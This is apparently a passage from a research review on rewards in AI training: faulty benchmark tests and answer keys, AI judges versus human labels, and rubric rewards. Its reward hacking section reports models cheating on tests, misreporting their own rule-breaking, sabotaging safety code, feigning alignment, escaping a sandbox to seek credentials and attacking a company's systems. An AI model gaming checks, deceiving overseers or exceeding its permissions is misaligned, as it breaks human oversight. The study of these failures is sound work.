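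A judge that returned only a verdict held up much better, staying within 0.004 of GPT-4o's average reward throughout training. Most judges write out some reasoning first, which gives a misleading answer more opportunity to influence them. One run doesn't show that all verdict-only judges are safe, but the experiments do show that accuracy on stored examples is a poor guide to how a judge will perform in training. The next section covers the errors judges make on open-ended work, where they have no answer key.

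### Faults in the keys and tests

If the answer key is wrong, even a perfect comparison produces a wrong label, and the label stays wrong each time the question comes up. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the supposedly wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used as labels in the experiments on random and incorrect rewards. In a first sample of 20, eight were right.

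Zhu and Kang then checked the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed the valid answers to each problem, and a program and a GPT-5 judge compared the supposedly wrong answers with that list. The researchers inspected samples by hand and corrected the judge's instructions until a sample of 100 contained no errors. They removed 16.4% of the dataset this way.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on the remaining answers, which were all wrong, than when trained on correct ones. That was about the same score as when it was rewarded for format alone. It still beat the untrained model when each had one attempt, so the earlier puzzle about this model remains. Averaged over five benchmarks, the drop in score grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 when all were. Five newer training algorithms, including some designed for noisy rewards, did no better than ordinary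 GRPO when half the answers were wrong.

These wrong answers were especially harmful because they came from a model like the policy. Unlike random flips, they favored mistakes that the policy already tended to make.

Human annotators make such errors too. Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. One researcher proposed corrections, a second checked them, and a third helped settle disagreements. They corrected 372 examples, or 62%. Models trained on the original examples scored 5% to 12% lower than models trained on the corrected ones. Human labels may therefore be an unreliable standard for judging AI feedback.

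Audits of well-known benchmarks have also found many faults. In SWE-bench Verified, models try to fix real bugs, and tests score their fixes. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI chose those problems because models failed on them, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, had this fault. In July, OpenAI reported faults in about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind.

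SWE-bench Verified also accepts wrong solutions. In another 2026 audit, which *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* discusses, Rajan used an automated search to find patches that were known to be wrong but passed the tests. It found them for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified and at least 25% of those sampled from R2E-Gym, a collection of training environments. The public scores of 134 model submissions also appeared too high on the tasks with this weakness.

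Mathematical benchmarks have similar flaws. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard problems, after finding errors that affected 42% of them. The most difficult tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Benchmarks for formal proofs can also be wrong. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an audit of five Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some formal statements were trivially true, and others were impossible to prove.

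### Reward hacking

A policy is reward hacking when it raises its reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure. Several organisations have measured how often finished models take shortcuts of this kind. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. The non-profit Center for AI Safety publishes CheatBench, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports its October 2026 results. The security company Gray Swan measures reward hacking in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, and its figures below come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

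| Test | Lowest reported rate (%) | Highest reported rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AISI cybersecurity tasks | 7.8 (Claude Mythos Preview) | 14.1 (GPT-5.4) |
| CheatBench | 11 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 78 (Grok) |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker | 0.8 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

The rates aren't comparable across tests, because the tests count different things. CheatBench deliberately puts a tempting shortcut in each task, and 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* points out that the instructions did not expressly forbid it. A user might therefore see some of what the benchmark counts as cheating as ordinary resourcefulness. Rates also vary by type of task within one test. In the September results, Claude Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 5% of the game tasks and in all of the tasks involving complex reports or knowledge questions.

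Researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. NIST, the US standards agency, describes work in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that no model could pass honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable ones generally cheated more often. AISI found no clear link in its tests and attributed the differences largely to how companies train their models. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) calls the results mixed but concludes that cheating methods become more sophisticated.

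Asking a model afterwards whether it broke the rules isn't reliable. In AISI's experiments, models described their own prohibited actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI used a language model to spot the violations and treats its violation rates as lower bounds because the language model may have missed some.

These tests don't show which part of training caused the behaviour, but smaller experiments have followed it as it develops. *Checking the Checkers* reports that two of eight models learned to hack a deliberately exploitable checker through reinforcement learning alone. Researchers also had six models first imitate another model's solutions, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the six then began to hack within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. A model may therefore learn to hack from example answers and then be rewarded for it during reinforcement learning.

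A model that learns to hack its reward can also start to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an experiment in which it gave a model information about reward hacking and then trained it on real programming tasks with known weaknesses. MPost's *Anthropic Study Reveals Claude AI Developing Deceptive Behaviors Without Explicit Training* (2025) reports that other misbehaviour increased when the model learned to hack. In one test, the model sabotaged code for safety research in 12% of trials. When researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, the reasoning in half of its responses suggested that it was pretending to share its developers' aims.

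An Anthropic experiment in August 2026, summarised in Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026), had a similar result. After learning to exploit flawed programming environments, the model sometimes broke out of a restricted area and tried to obtain credentials in simulated security tests. Anthropic deliberately chose the flawed environments in both experiments, so they don't measure how often ordinary training has these effects.

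At least one serious case has occurred outside a simulation. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

### Which repairs helped

Fixing the environment has produced some of the clearest improvements. *Checking the Checkers* reports that closing weaknesses in the scoring of tasks for AI agents cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the share of tasks the agents completed. Another project's automated repair process fixed nine of eleven exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. But when language models wrote new tests to repair faulty suites, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected even the reference solution, which replaced false acceptances with false rejections.

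A developer can also measure the check's errors on the policy's own outputs. For the Python problems discussed earlier, 16 sampled programs per task were enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false acceptances. This method takes little effort, but it finds only faults that the current policy already triggers fairly often.

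If a perfect check exists but is expensive, using it occasionally may be enough. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker at every tenth step largely fixed the stalls, but fixing the collapses required using it at every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept its bad habit but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Mathematical corrections work best for errors that resemble random ones. One method sends about 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections to a small judge model, uses the results to estimate the false rejection rate, and adjusts the updates. It raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 with planted errors that depended on format, and by 1.2 to 2.8 points with a real checker. The same method failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, even when they supplied the true error rates. Nobody has tested it against errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

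Judges can learn to resist known tricks. In one study, researchers found outputs that fooled a judge and trained it to reject them. Average false acceptances during reinforcement learning fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judge recurred. But a new search still found outputs that fooled the improved judge between 8.75% and 31% of the time, so the retraining has to continue for as long as the policy keeps changing.

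One of Anthropic's fixes reduced the wider misbehaviour that came with reward hacking but left the hacking itself in place. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the company changed the model's training instructions to say that reward hacking was allowed. The model then misbehaved far less in other ways, while strict warnings against hacking made that misbehaviour worse. Anthropic's explanation is that a model that learns to hack with permission doesn't connect hacking with deception and sabotage. Ordinary RLHF was only a partial fix, because the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when programming.

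Telling a finished model to follow the rules may still help. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating effectively. But if the reward contradicts a warning given during training, every successful hack also reinforces disobeying the warning.

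## Does an AI judge label as well as a person?

Many of the judges in the previous section could compare an answer with an answer key. Most requests have no key, so the judge has to assess the answer without one, as a human annotator does. Developers can test an AI judge's labels by measuring how often they agree with people's, or by training one policy on AI labels and another on human labels and asking people which policy writes better answers. The best-known comparison used both tests, and the AI labels did better on the second than on the first.

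### From a prompt to a reward

Researchers at Google released that comparison, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, in 2023 and published it in 2024. One of its tasks was summarising Reddit posts. The writer of one post had adopted kittens that turned out to have a parasite, and wanted the adoption fee back.

The judge's prompt for such a post starts with instructions. A short version contains only the question of which of two summaries is better, while a long version explains what makes a summary coherent, accurate and complete. A few solved examples may follow. The post and the two summaries come next, and the prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", which the judge must complete with a 1 or a 2.

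The researchers record the probabilities that the judge gives to "1" and "2", rescaled to add up to 1. A result of 0.6 and 0.4 shows only a slight preference for the first summary, which a label of "1" alone would not show. To have the judge reason first, they ask it to explain which summary is better, add the explanation to the prompt and then read the two probabilities.

Judges often favour an answer because of its position. The researchers therefore show the judge every pair in both orders and average the results. Suppose a judge gives summary A a probability of 0.9 when A comes second and 0.3 when A comes first. It has picked the second summary both times, but the average for A is 0.6, so the label still records a slight preference for A's content.

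These averages become the labels for a reward model, as in RLHF. The reward model learns from outputs that the policy wrote before this training, so its scores may become less reliable as the policy changes. A variant called direct RLAIF avoids this by dropping the reward model. The judge rates each new output from 1 to 10, and the training program weights the possible ratings by their probabilities:

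score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If a judge gives 7 and 8 a probability of one half each, its score is 7.5, which the program rescales to between −1 and 1. The drawback is that the judge has to score every output in the training run, whereas with a reward model it labels the comparisons only once.

The prompt's wording made a modest difference. On summaries, the short instructions gave 76.1% agreement with human labels, and the long ones with an explanation gave 78.0%. Solved examples helped only when the judge compared answers for harmlessness. On summaries, eight examples cut agreement to 69.8%.

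### A draw with human labels

The Google researchers used the large version of PaLM 2, a 2023 model family, as the judge and the extra-small version as the policy. They took human labels from existing OpenAI and Anthropic datasets. People then ranked the finished policies' outputs without knowing how each policy had been trained. The table shows how often people preferred each policy. "Starting model" means the policy before reinforcement learning, and the adjusted figures estimate the result if both outputs had been the same length.

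| Comparison | Summaries (%) | Summaries, adjusted for length (%) | Helpful dialogue (%) | Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF over starting model | 73 | 61 | 64 | 61 |
| RLAIF over starting model | 71 | 59 | 63 | 61 |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50 | 47 | 52 | 50 |

The two methods tied on both tasks. But more than half of their lead on summaries came from length, because both policies had learned to write longer summaries, which people tended to prefer. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither method produced a meaningful improvement once the researchers corrected for length, so a tie there is little evidence about the quality of the labels.

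On a third task, harmless dialogue, AI labels did better than human ones. People rated 88% of the RLAIF policy's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting model. However, this test measured only harmlessness, and a policy can score well on it by refusing many requests.

The judge looks weaker in direct comparisons with human labels. It agreed with them 78.0% of the time on summaries, 69.1% on helpful dialogue and 72.1% on harmless dialogue. The researchers compare the figure for summaries with an earlier estimate that annotators agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time. This comparison favors the judge, because the researchers kept only pairs on which the annotator was confident, which are probably easier.

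Reward models trained on AI labels also predicted people's choices less accurately than those trained on human labels. On summaries, accuracy was 74.2% with AI labels and 79.3% with human labels, and on helpful dialogue it was 67.8% and 76.0%. Yet the policies trained with the two kinds of reward model performed about equally well. The researchers conclude that a reward model's accuracy does not fully predict how useful it is in training. In one experiment, labels from the better prompt produced a less accurate reward model but a policy that people preferred over the other 59% of the time.

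Human and AI labels together worked no better than human labels alone. The researchers estimated that an AI label cost $0.06, including judging each pair in both orders, about a tenth of the $0.67 for a human label. They used the prices of GPT-4 and Google's annotation service at the time, and left out the cost of training annotators. At Lambert's more recent prices, given in the first section, a human label costs more than a hundred times as much as an AI label.

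This was a fair test of AI feedback for short summaries and chat, with a small policy that had plenty of room to improve. It can't show whether an AI judge could replace an expert in assessing long, specialised answers from a much stronger model.

### Was it the feedback or the teacher?

Developers first trained many open models of the period to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then used GPT-4 as the judge for AI feedback. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) suspected that the second step helped mainly because GPT-4 was a better model than GPT-3.5. They tested this by having GPT-4 write the example answers too.

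With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, AI feedback usually added more than ten percentage points to a model's win rate against an old version of GPT-3. But models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers did as well or better. When training began with GPT-4's answers and continued with GPT-4's feedback, the feedback added little or nothing. The pattern was the same when Claude was the teacher and judge.

Sharma and colleagues explain this with a simulation in which a model chooses among 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile for quality and the student's around the 40th. Imitation brings the student close to the teacher's level. Feedback improves the student much less, because the student almost never chooses a very good answer that training could reinforce. GRPO has a similar difficulty when every answer in a group is wrong.

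The case for comparing answers instead of writing them is also weaker for an AI than for a person. People usually find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a good one, but a language model may use more computation to compare two answers than to write one, because it has to read the request and both answers.

No people rated the results. GPT-4 scored the finished models in the main experiments, so the models trained by imitation may have scored well partly because of a bias towards answers like GPT-4's own. But GPT-4 had also supplied the feedback, using the same prompt, which should have favoured the models trained on that feedback.

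The same explanation may partly apply to the Google experiment. Its starting model for summaries had learned from summaries written by Reddit users, and people preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the Reddit users' summaries about 79% of the time. Training the small model directly on the large model's summaries might have produced much of the gain, but the researchers didn't report that comparison.

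Imitation has a limit, however, because a company training the strongest model available has no stronger one to copy. Later results also suggest that feedback can improve a model beyond what it learns from good examples. DeepSeek's R1 improved a great deal on general requests in its final stage of training, after it learned from a large set of examples. But AI judges measured that improvement, so it is weak evidence about what people would prefer.

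### Errors that don't average out

RLAIF replaces people's preferences with an AI judge's. Collecting more labels from the judge gives a better estimate of its preferences, but doesn't show how far they differ from people's.

Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 50% of the time, and a judge chooses it 60% of the time. With 100 labels, the estimate of the judge's rate has a standard error of about five percentage points. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to half a percentage point, but the estimate is still close to 60%. Under the reward model formula in the first section, a 60% preference gives longer answers an extra 0.4 points of reward, so reinforcement learning makes them more common.

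Human labels can have the same problem. The raters in the Google experiment seem to have preferred longer summaries, and more raters of the same kind would have shared that preference. It is an error if developers want to measure something else, such as accuracy, but not if they want to satisfy the raters.

People can label some of the same pairs to reveal the judge's bias. Liu and colleagues point to recent work on combining many biased AI labels with a small number of good human ones. In the simplest version, developers find the average difference between the AI and human labels on the shared pairs and subtract it from the judge's result. With 400 shared pairs and a judge that agrees with people 78% of the time, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 2.3 points, compared with 2.5 for the 400 human labels alone, so adding the judge saves little human work in this case.

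Position bias is easier to deal with, because developers know which answer came first. In the Google experiment, which showed each pair in both orders, the large judge chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, the small judge for 21% and the extra-small judge for 56%. In these cases the large judge nearly always chose the first answer, while the other two nearly always chose the second. These figures are for 2023 models, and the trend suggests that more capable judges are less affected. Presenting each pair in both orders is still an easy precaution.

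Developers can't remove a judge's preference for its own style by swapping the order of the answers. If the teacher, the judge and the final examiner are the same model, as in the experiments by Sharma and colleagues, a high score could mean that the answers are good or that they are written in the model's own style. A different examiner, or better still a sample of human ratings, would help to distinguish the two.

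Averaging repeated judgments from the same AI judge can make its labels match people's less often. Google researchers had their judge write 16 different explanations for each pair of summaries and averaged the resulting preferences. Agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. In one of the more random samples, the judge preferred the vaguer of two summaries of a post about a kitten because it wrongly attributed to that summary a detail found only in the other.

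### Can a model judge itself?

A model can learn from its own judgments nearly as well as from a larger model's, even when its own agree less often with human labels. When the extra-small PaLM 2 model replaced the large one as the judge of summaries, agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% to 62.7%. People preferred the policy trained with the small judge to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large judge, and the difference was not statistically significant.

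Direct RLAIF with the extra-small judge did even better, at 74%. For helpful dialogue, the judge was exactly the same model as the starting policy, and people preferred the trained policy 66% of the time. Adjusting for length reduced the figure for summaries to 65%.

A judge that is right on fewer than two-thirds of pairs can still help, probably because many of its mistakes act like the random errors described in the previous section. The judge also stayed fixed during this training, unlike the majority votes discussed earlier.

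But if the model has learned something false, it will probably miss the same error when judging an answer, and more self-judging won't correct it. Success in these experiments also doesn't rule out the late collapses seen with other self-generated rewards.

### Judging tasks that have a right answer

Researchers can measure a judge's mistakes more directly on tasks with definite outcomes. The AI judge in the previous section made far more mistakes on maths answers than a rule-based checker did. Judges are more useful where nobody has written a checker. This is common for tasks on a computer, because each task needs its own test and some requests are too open-ended for one.

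In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,019 attempts by AI agents to complete tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three annotators independently studied each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. The work took about 800 hours, or roughly 47 minutes per attempt. The researchers then asked 27 models whether each attempt had succeeded, giving them the last five screenshots and the agent's written reasoning and actions.

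The researchers selected 284 of the attempts as a hard set, mostly cases that had divided the annotators. About 70% of this set were failures. The table shows results for some of the judges. The gap is the share of successes a judge passes minus the share of failures it passes (a − b in the previous section).

| Judge | Accuracy, all attempts (%) | Accuracy, hard set (%) | Successes passed, hard set (%) | Failures passed, hard set (%) | Gap, hard set (points) |
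|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7 | 69.7 | 69.8 | 30.3 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 32.3 | 34.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7 | 59.2 | 90.7 | 54.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.0 | 39.4 | 90.7 | 82.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4 | 31.1 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 0.3 |

The best judges did well on ordinary attempts, but on the hard set even Claude Opus 4.8 was no more accurate than a program that called every attempt a failure. Accuracy alone is misleading here, because such a program has a gap of zero and would be useless for training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got fewer verdicts right than GPT-5.5 but had a slightly larger gap. Stronger models released since then may do better.

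Qwen3-VL-30B passed almost everything in the hard set. Most other judges were lenient too. Wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes by three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. The most common mistake was to accept an unfinished task as complete.

The judges relied heavily on what the agent had written. Removing the agent's reasoning and its record of actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing which screenshots the judges saw moved accuracy by less than half a point. If a judge accepts an agent's report that it has finished, a policy in training can earn more reward by sounding more confident. A policy can learn to exploit this kind of error, which stalled or ruined training in the cases described in the previous section.

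A majority vote of three top judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. At least one judge in the pool gave the correct verdict on 99% of attempts, but a developer who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which judge is right. Running the same judge again on the same attempt, with some randomness in its output, changed 6% to 9% of verdicts.

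Judging the whole set with Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100, or ten cents per attempt. This is far cheaper than 47 minutes of human work but expensive for training, which may need millions of verdicts. Sun and colleagues therefore trained two smaller open judges on verdicts from stronger models, without new human labels. They kept only attempts on which nearly all the stronger judges agreed and gave extra attention to false claims of success. The larger judge reached 85.6% on the full set and 62.7% on the hard set. The researchers estimate that the small judges cost 30 to 60 times less than the leading models.

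AI judges were much worse at grading how well an agent had completed a task. When an attempt succeeded, they tended to give it top marks for following the user's intention, regardless of what the agent had done along the way. They could rank attempts better than their marks suggested, so part of the problem was where they set the cutoffs between grades.

These results come from comparing AI judges with carefully reviewed verdicts. An ordinary annotator working alone would also make mistakes, especially on the hard set. Human-written checking programs can also be wrong. In a pilot study, even the best judges disagreed with existing programs on about a quarter of desktop tasks, and a disagreement alone doesn't show which was wrong.

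### Testing a judge before it replaces annotators

A fairer question for a developer is whether the judge is about as good as the next annotator they would hire. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of this that needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 examples. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the judge agree with the others.

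Suppose Ana prefers the first of two answers, while Ben, Carla and the judge prefer the second. With Ana left out, the judge agrees with both Ben and Carla while Ana agrees with neither, so the judge wins. With Ben left out, he and the judge each agree with Carla but not with Ana, so they tie, which counts in favour of both.

Over the whole sample, the judge beats an annotator if

share of examples where the judge does at least as well > share where the annotator does at least as well − ε

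and the difference is too large to put down to chance. If the judge does at least as well as Ana on 80% of examples and Ana does at least as well as the judge on 85%, the judge can still win with ε = 0.2, because 80% is more than 65%. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests at once.

The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of AI labels. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. A judge that passes may therefore be somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and the test allows the largest gap when those people are experts. A developer may accept slightly less accurate labels for restaurant reviews but not for skin lesions.

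They tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets. For eight of those datasets, the table shows the best result when the judge received instructions but no solved examples.

| Task | Annotators | Share beaten by the best judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Identify how climate articles frame the subject | 4 skilled | 100 |
| Score features of skin lesions | 6 skilled | 100 |
| Rate the quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 92 |
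| Identify sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 90 |
| Assess emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 75 |
| Identify how two words are related | 8 crowd workers | 50 |
| Rate summaries on four criteria | 3 experts | 0 |
| Choose the better of two conversations | 3 experts | 0 |

The judges were best at sorting text into clear categories. A single overall score could hide large differences within a task. On skin lesions, all the judges passed on questions about colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. On emotional support, all of them passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine criteria. Those four often required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context.

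Giving the judges four solved examples allowed two of them to pass the test on summaries, apparently because the examples showed how people used the scale. No judge passed on the conversations with any prompt, although of the ten tasks, this one is the closest to the comparisons used in RLAIF. The best judge agreed with the majority 68% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed with each other 66% of the time, so the judge may have been no worse than the experts. The dataset was small, and failing the test means only that the evidence for replacing people was too weak.

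Many annotation projects can't use this test, because different people label different examples. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for those projects. The method draws at least three human labels for each example, replaces one with the judge's label and measures how much agreement changes, after allowing for agreement by chance. It repeats this on many random samples. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If human agreement is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement with the judge included must stay above 0.56.

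The test covered 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Whether a judge passed depended most on the task. In many of the passing cases, agreement went up when the judge replaced a person, which suggests that the judge was closer to the annotators' shared view than a typical annotator was. On those tasks the judge was the better labeller, provided that developers want the shared view.

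If the judge passes, the result applies only to the sampled outputs, so developers need to repeat the test with new human labels as training changes the policy's outputs. About 100 examples per round are often enough.

Omar and colleagues point out that an AI judge can pass the test while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, because the test compares the judge with a typical annotator from the whole pool. They suggest running the test separately for each group, which requires enough people from each group to label the same examples.

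## How far do rubrics extend checking to open-ended work?

An AI judge that can't be trusted with an overall verdict may still answer narrower questions well, as judges did on the colour of skin lesions. Rubrics make use of this by giving the judge a written list of criteria, usually specific to one request. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and a program combines the marks into a reward. A program can also check a few of the criteria, such as a word limit, but the rest still need the judge's opinion.

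### Scoring a reply to a patient

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, twists an ankle and asks whether ibuprofen is safe for the pain. It isn't, because the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding. The table applies a rubric with five criteria to three possible replies. The last criterion describes a dangerous mistake, so its weight is negative.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply that says to stop warfarin | Reply with only the ibuprofen warning | Reply without the ibuprofen warning |
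|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin | 5 | Met | Met | Not met |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | 2 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Lists signs that need urgent care | 2 | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Recommends rest and ice | 1 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Tells the patient to stop taking warfarin | −3 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Score | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula:

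score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

A negative result counts as 0. The reply that says to stop warfarin earns 5 + 2 + 1 points for its good advice and loses 3 for the mistake, so it scores 5/10.

A doctor would not rate these replies equally. A patient who stops taking warfarin could have a stroke. The bare warning is curt, but it answers the question and does no harm. The reply without the warning gives sensible advice on other matters but doesn't answer the patient's question. With equal rewards, GRPO would treat all three alike. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that a policy can exploit such sums by meeting easier criteria to make up for missing a critical one.

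A developer could raise the penalty for the dangerous advice to 10, which would bring that reply's score down to 0. The developer could also show the judge the whole list and ask for a single mark from 1 to 10. One mistake can then outweigh everything else, but it is harder to see how the judge reached the mark.

### Do rubrics improve training?

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested both ways of combining the marks on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the science ones, working from a reference answer to each question. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini judged them, and GRPO updated the policy.

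The single mark worked better than the weighted sum. It also beat a mark out of ten from the same judge without a rubric, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7% on the science test GPQA-Diamond. A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the response is concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

The HealthBench result may overstate how well the method works, because the benchmark also scores answers with rubrics and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence, since that benchmark's multiple-choice questions have an answer key.

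Rubrics seem to help weak judges most. Gunjal and colleagues took medical answers that practitioners had approved and edited them to make worse versions. Judge models of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest improved most.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to 130,000 ordinary user requests. Four small models answered each request with varying success. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, then listed the ways an answer could fail and turned them into weighted yes-or-no questions. The same model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on each question, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. Where a program could test a requirement, they averaged the program's result with the model's score.

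They used the weighted scores to choose the better of two answers and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs. The table compares this with other sources of preferences. The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two use more general requests.

| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
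| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge without checklists | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork, a leading reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only checklists improved all five scores, but the paper's title overstates the result. The reward model did much better on AlpacaEval, and the checklists' clearest advantage was on following instructions, which is what they measure. When choosing the better of two answers, checklists were right on only 71.4% of the safety examples, compared with 93.0% for Skywork.

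The checklists helped the judge tell good responses from bad ones. For example, for a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, the judge without a checklist gave 100 to both a correct translation and a jumble of text in several languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0. The checking program for this request passed both responses.

### Criteria from people's comments

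Annotators often have reasons for preferring an answer, but a label such as "A is better" doesn't include them. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, recovered such reasons from a dataset of 40,821 requests, each with two answers. Up to three annotators wrote a short comment on each answer. A language model turned the comments into principles with a yes-or-no verdict, such as "accuracy of information: yes", and had to quote the words that supported each one.

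The researchers discarded principles without a genuine quotation and those that an answer met only partly. They then kept a principle only if every other annotator of that answer had made a similar point. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Three volunteers checked 126 of the remaining principles against the original comments, and a majority of them agreed with 88.9% of those principles. The filter removes one person's odd opinions, but also good points that only one person noticed.

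A reward model then learned to predict whether an answer satisfies a given principle. Its reward is

reward = log P(yes) − log P(no)

The reward is about 2.2 when the model puts the probability of "yes" at 90%, and 0 when it puts it at 50%. On JudgeBench, a test of picking the better answer, this model scored 76.3%, compared with 68.9% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same requests and answers. But the researchers had chosen a principle to suit each part of the test. When they used "accuracy of information" throughout, the model scored 70.9%, so most of its lead came from matching the principle to each part.

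The researchers also built a version that reasons before giving its verdict, and used it to train Qwen3-32B. The trained model's score on Arena Hard v2 rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 when it was trained with the ordinary reward model. Some of that difference may come from the reasoning, which the ordinary model didn't do. But on a test that includes clarity, repetition and relevance, the reasoning version scored lower than the faster one, at 83.8% against 91.6%.

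### Looking for the likeliest mistake

A complete rubric can be too long to use. A biography may contain dozens of facts, and a program may have to handle an unlimited number of inputs. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, therefore check one criterion at a time. If an output has to satisfy every criterion, then

overall mark = lowest mark on any criterion

so it is enough to find the criterion that fails.

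A second model, the critic, reads the policy's output, such as a biography of Michael Jackson, and picks out a claim that is probably wrong. An outside program checks the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. If it is right, the rewards are reversed. Both models train on these rewards, so the critic keeps looking for the policy's current weaknesses. A person who replied to Wentworth had suggested a similar division of work.

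Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on biographies of 120 people and tested it on 50 others. The table shows the results for eight-sentence biographies.

| Training method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct (%) | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3 | None |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3 | None |
| Check every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7 | 438,949 |
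| Check the critic's choice | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9 | 76,800 |

Training with the critic was slightly more effective and used less than a fifth of the checks. The reduction in checks was smaller for four-sentence biographies, which contain fewer facts. In a separate experiment on code, the method scored higher on average than earlier methods while using 9% of their training data.

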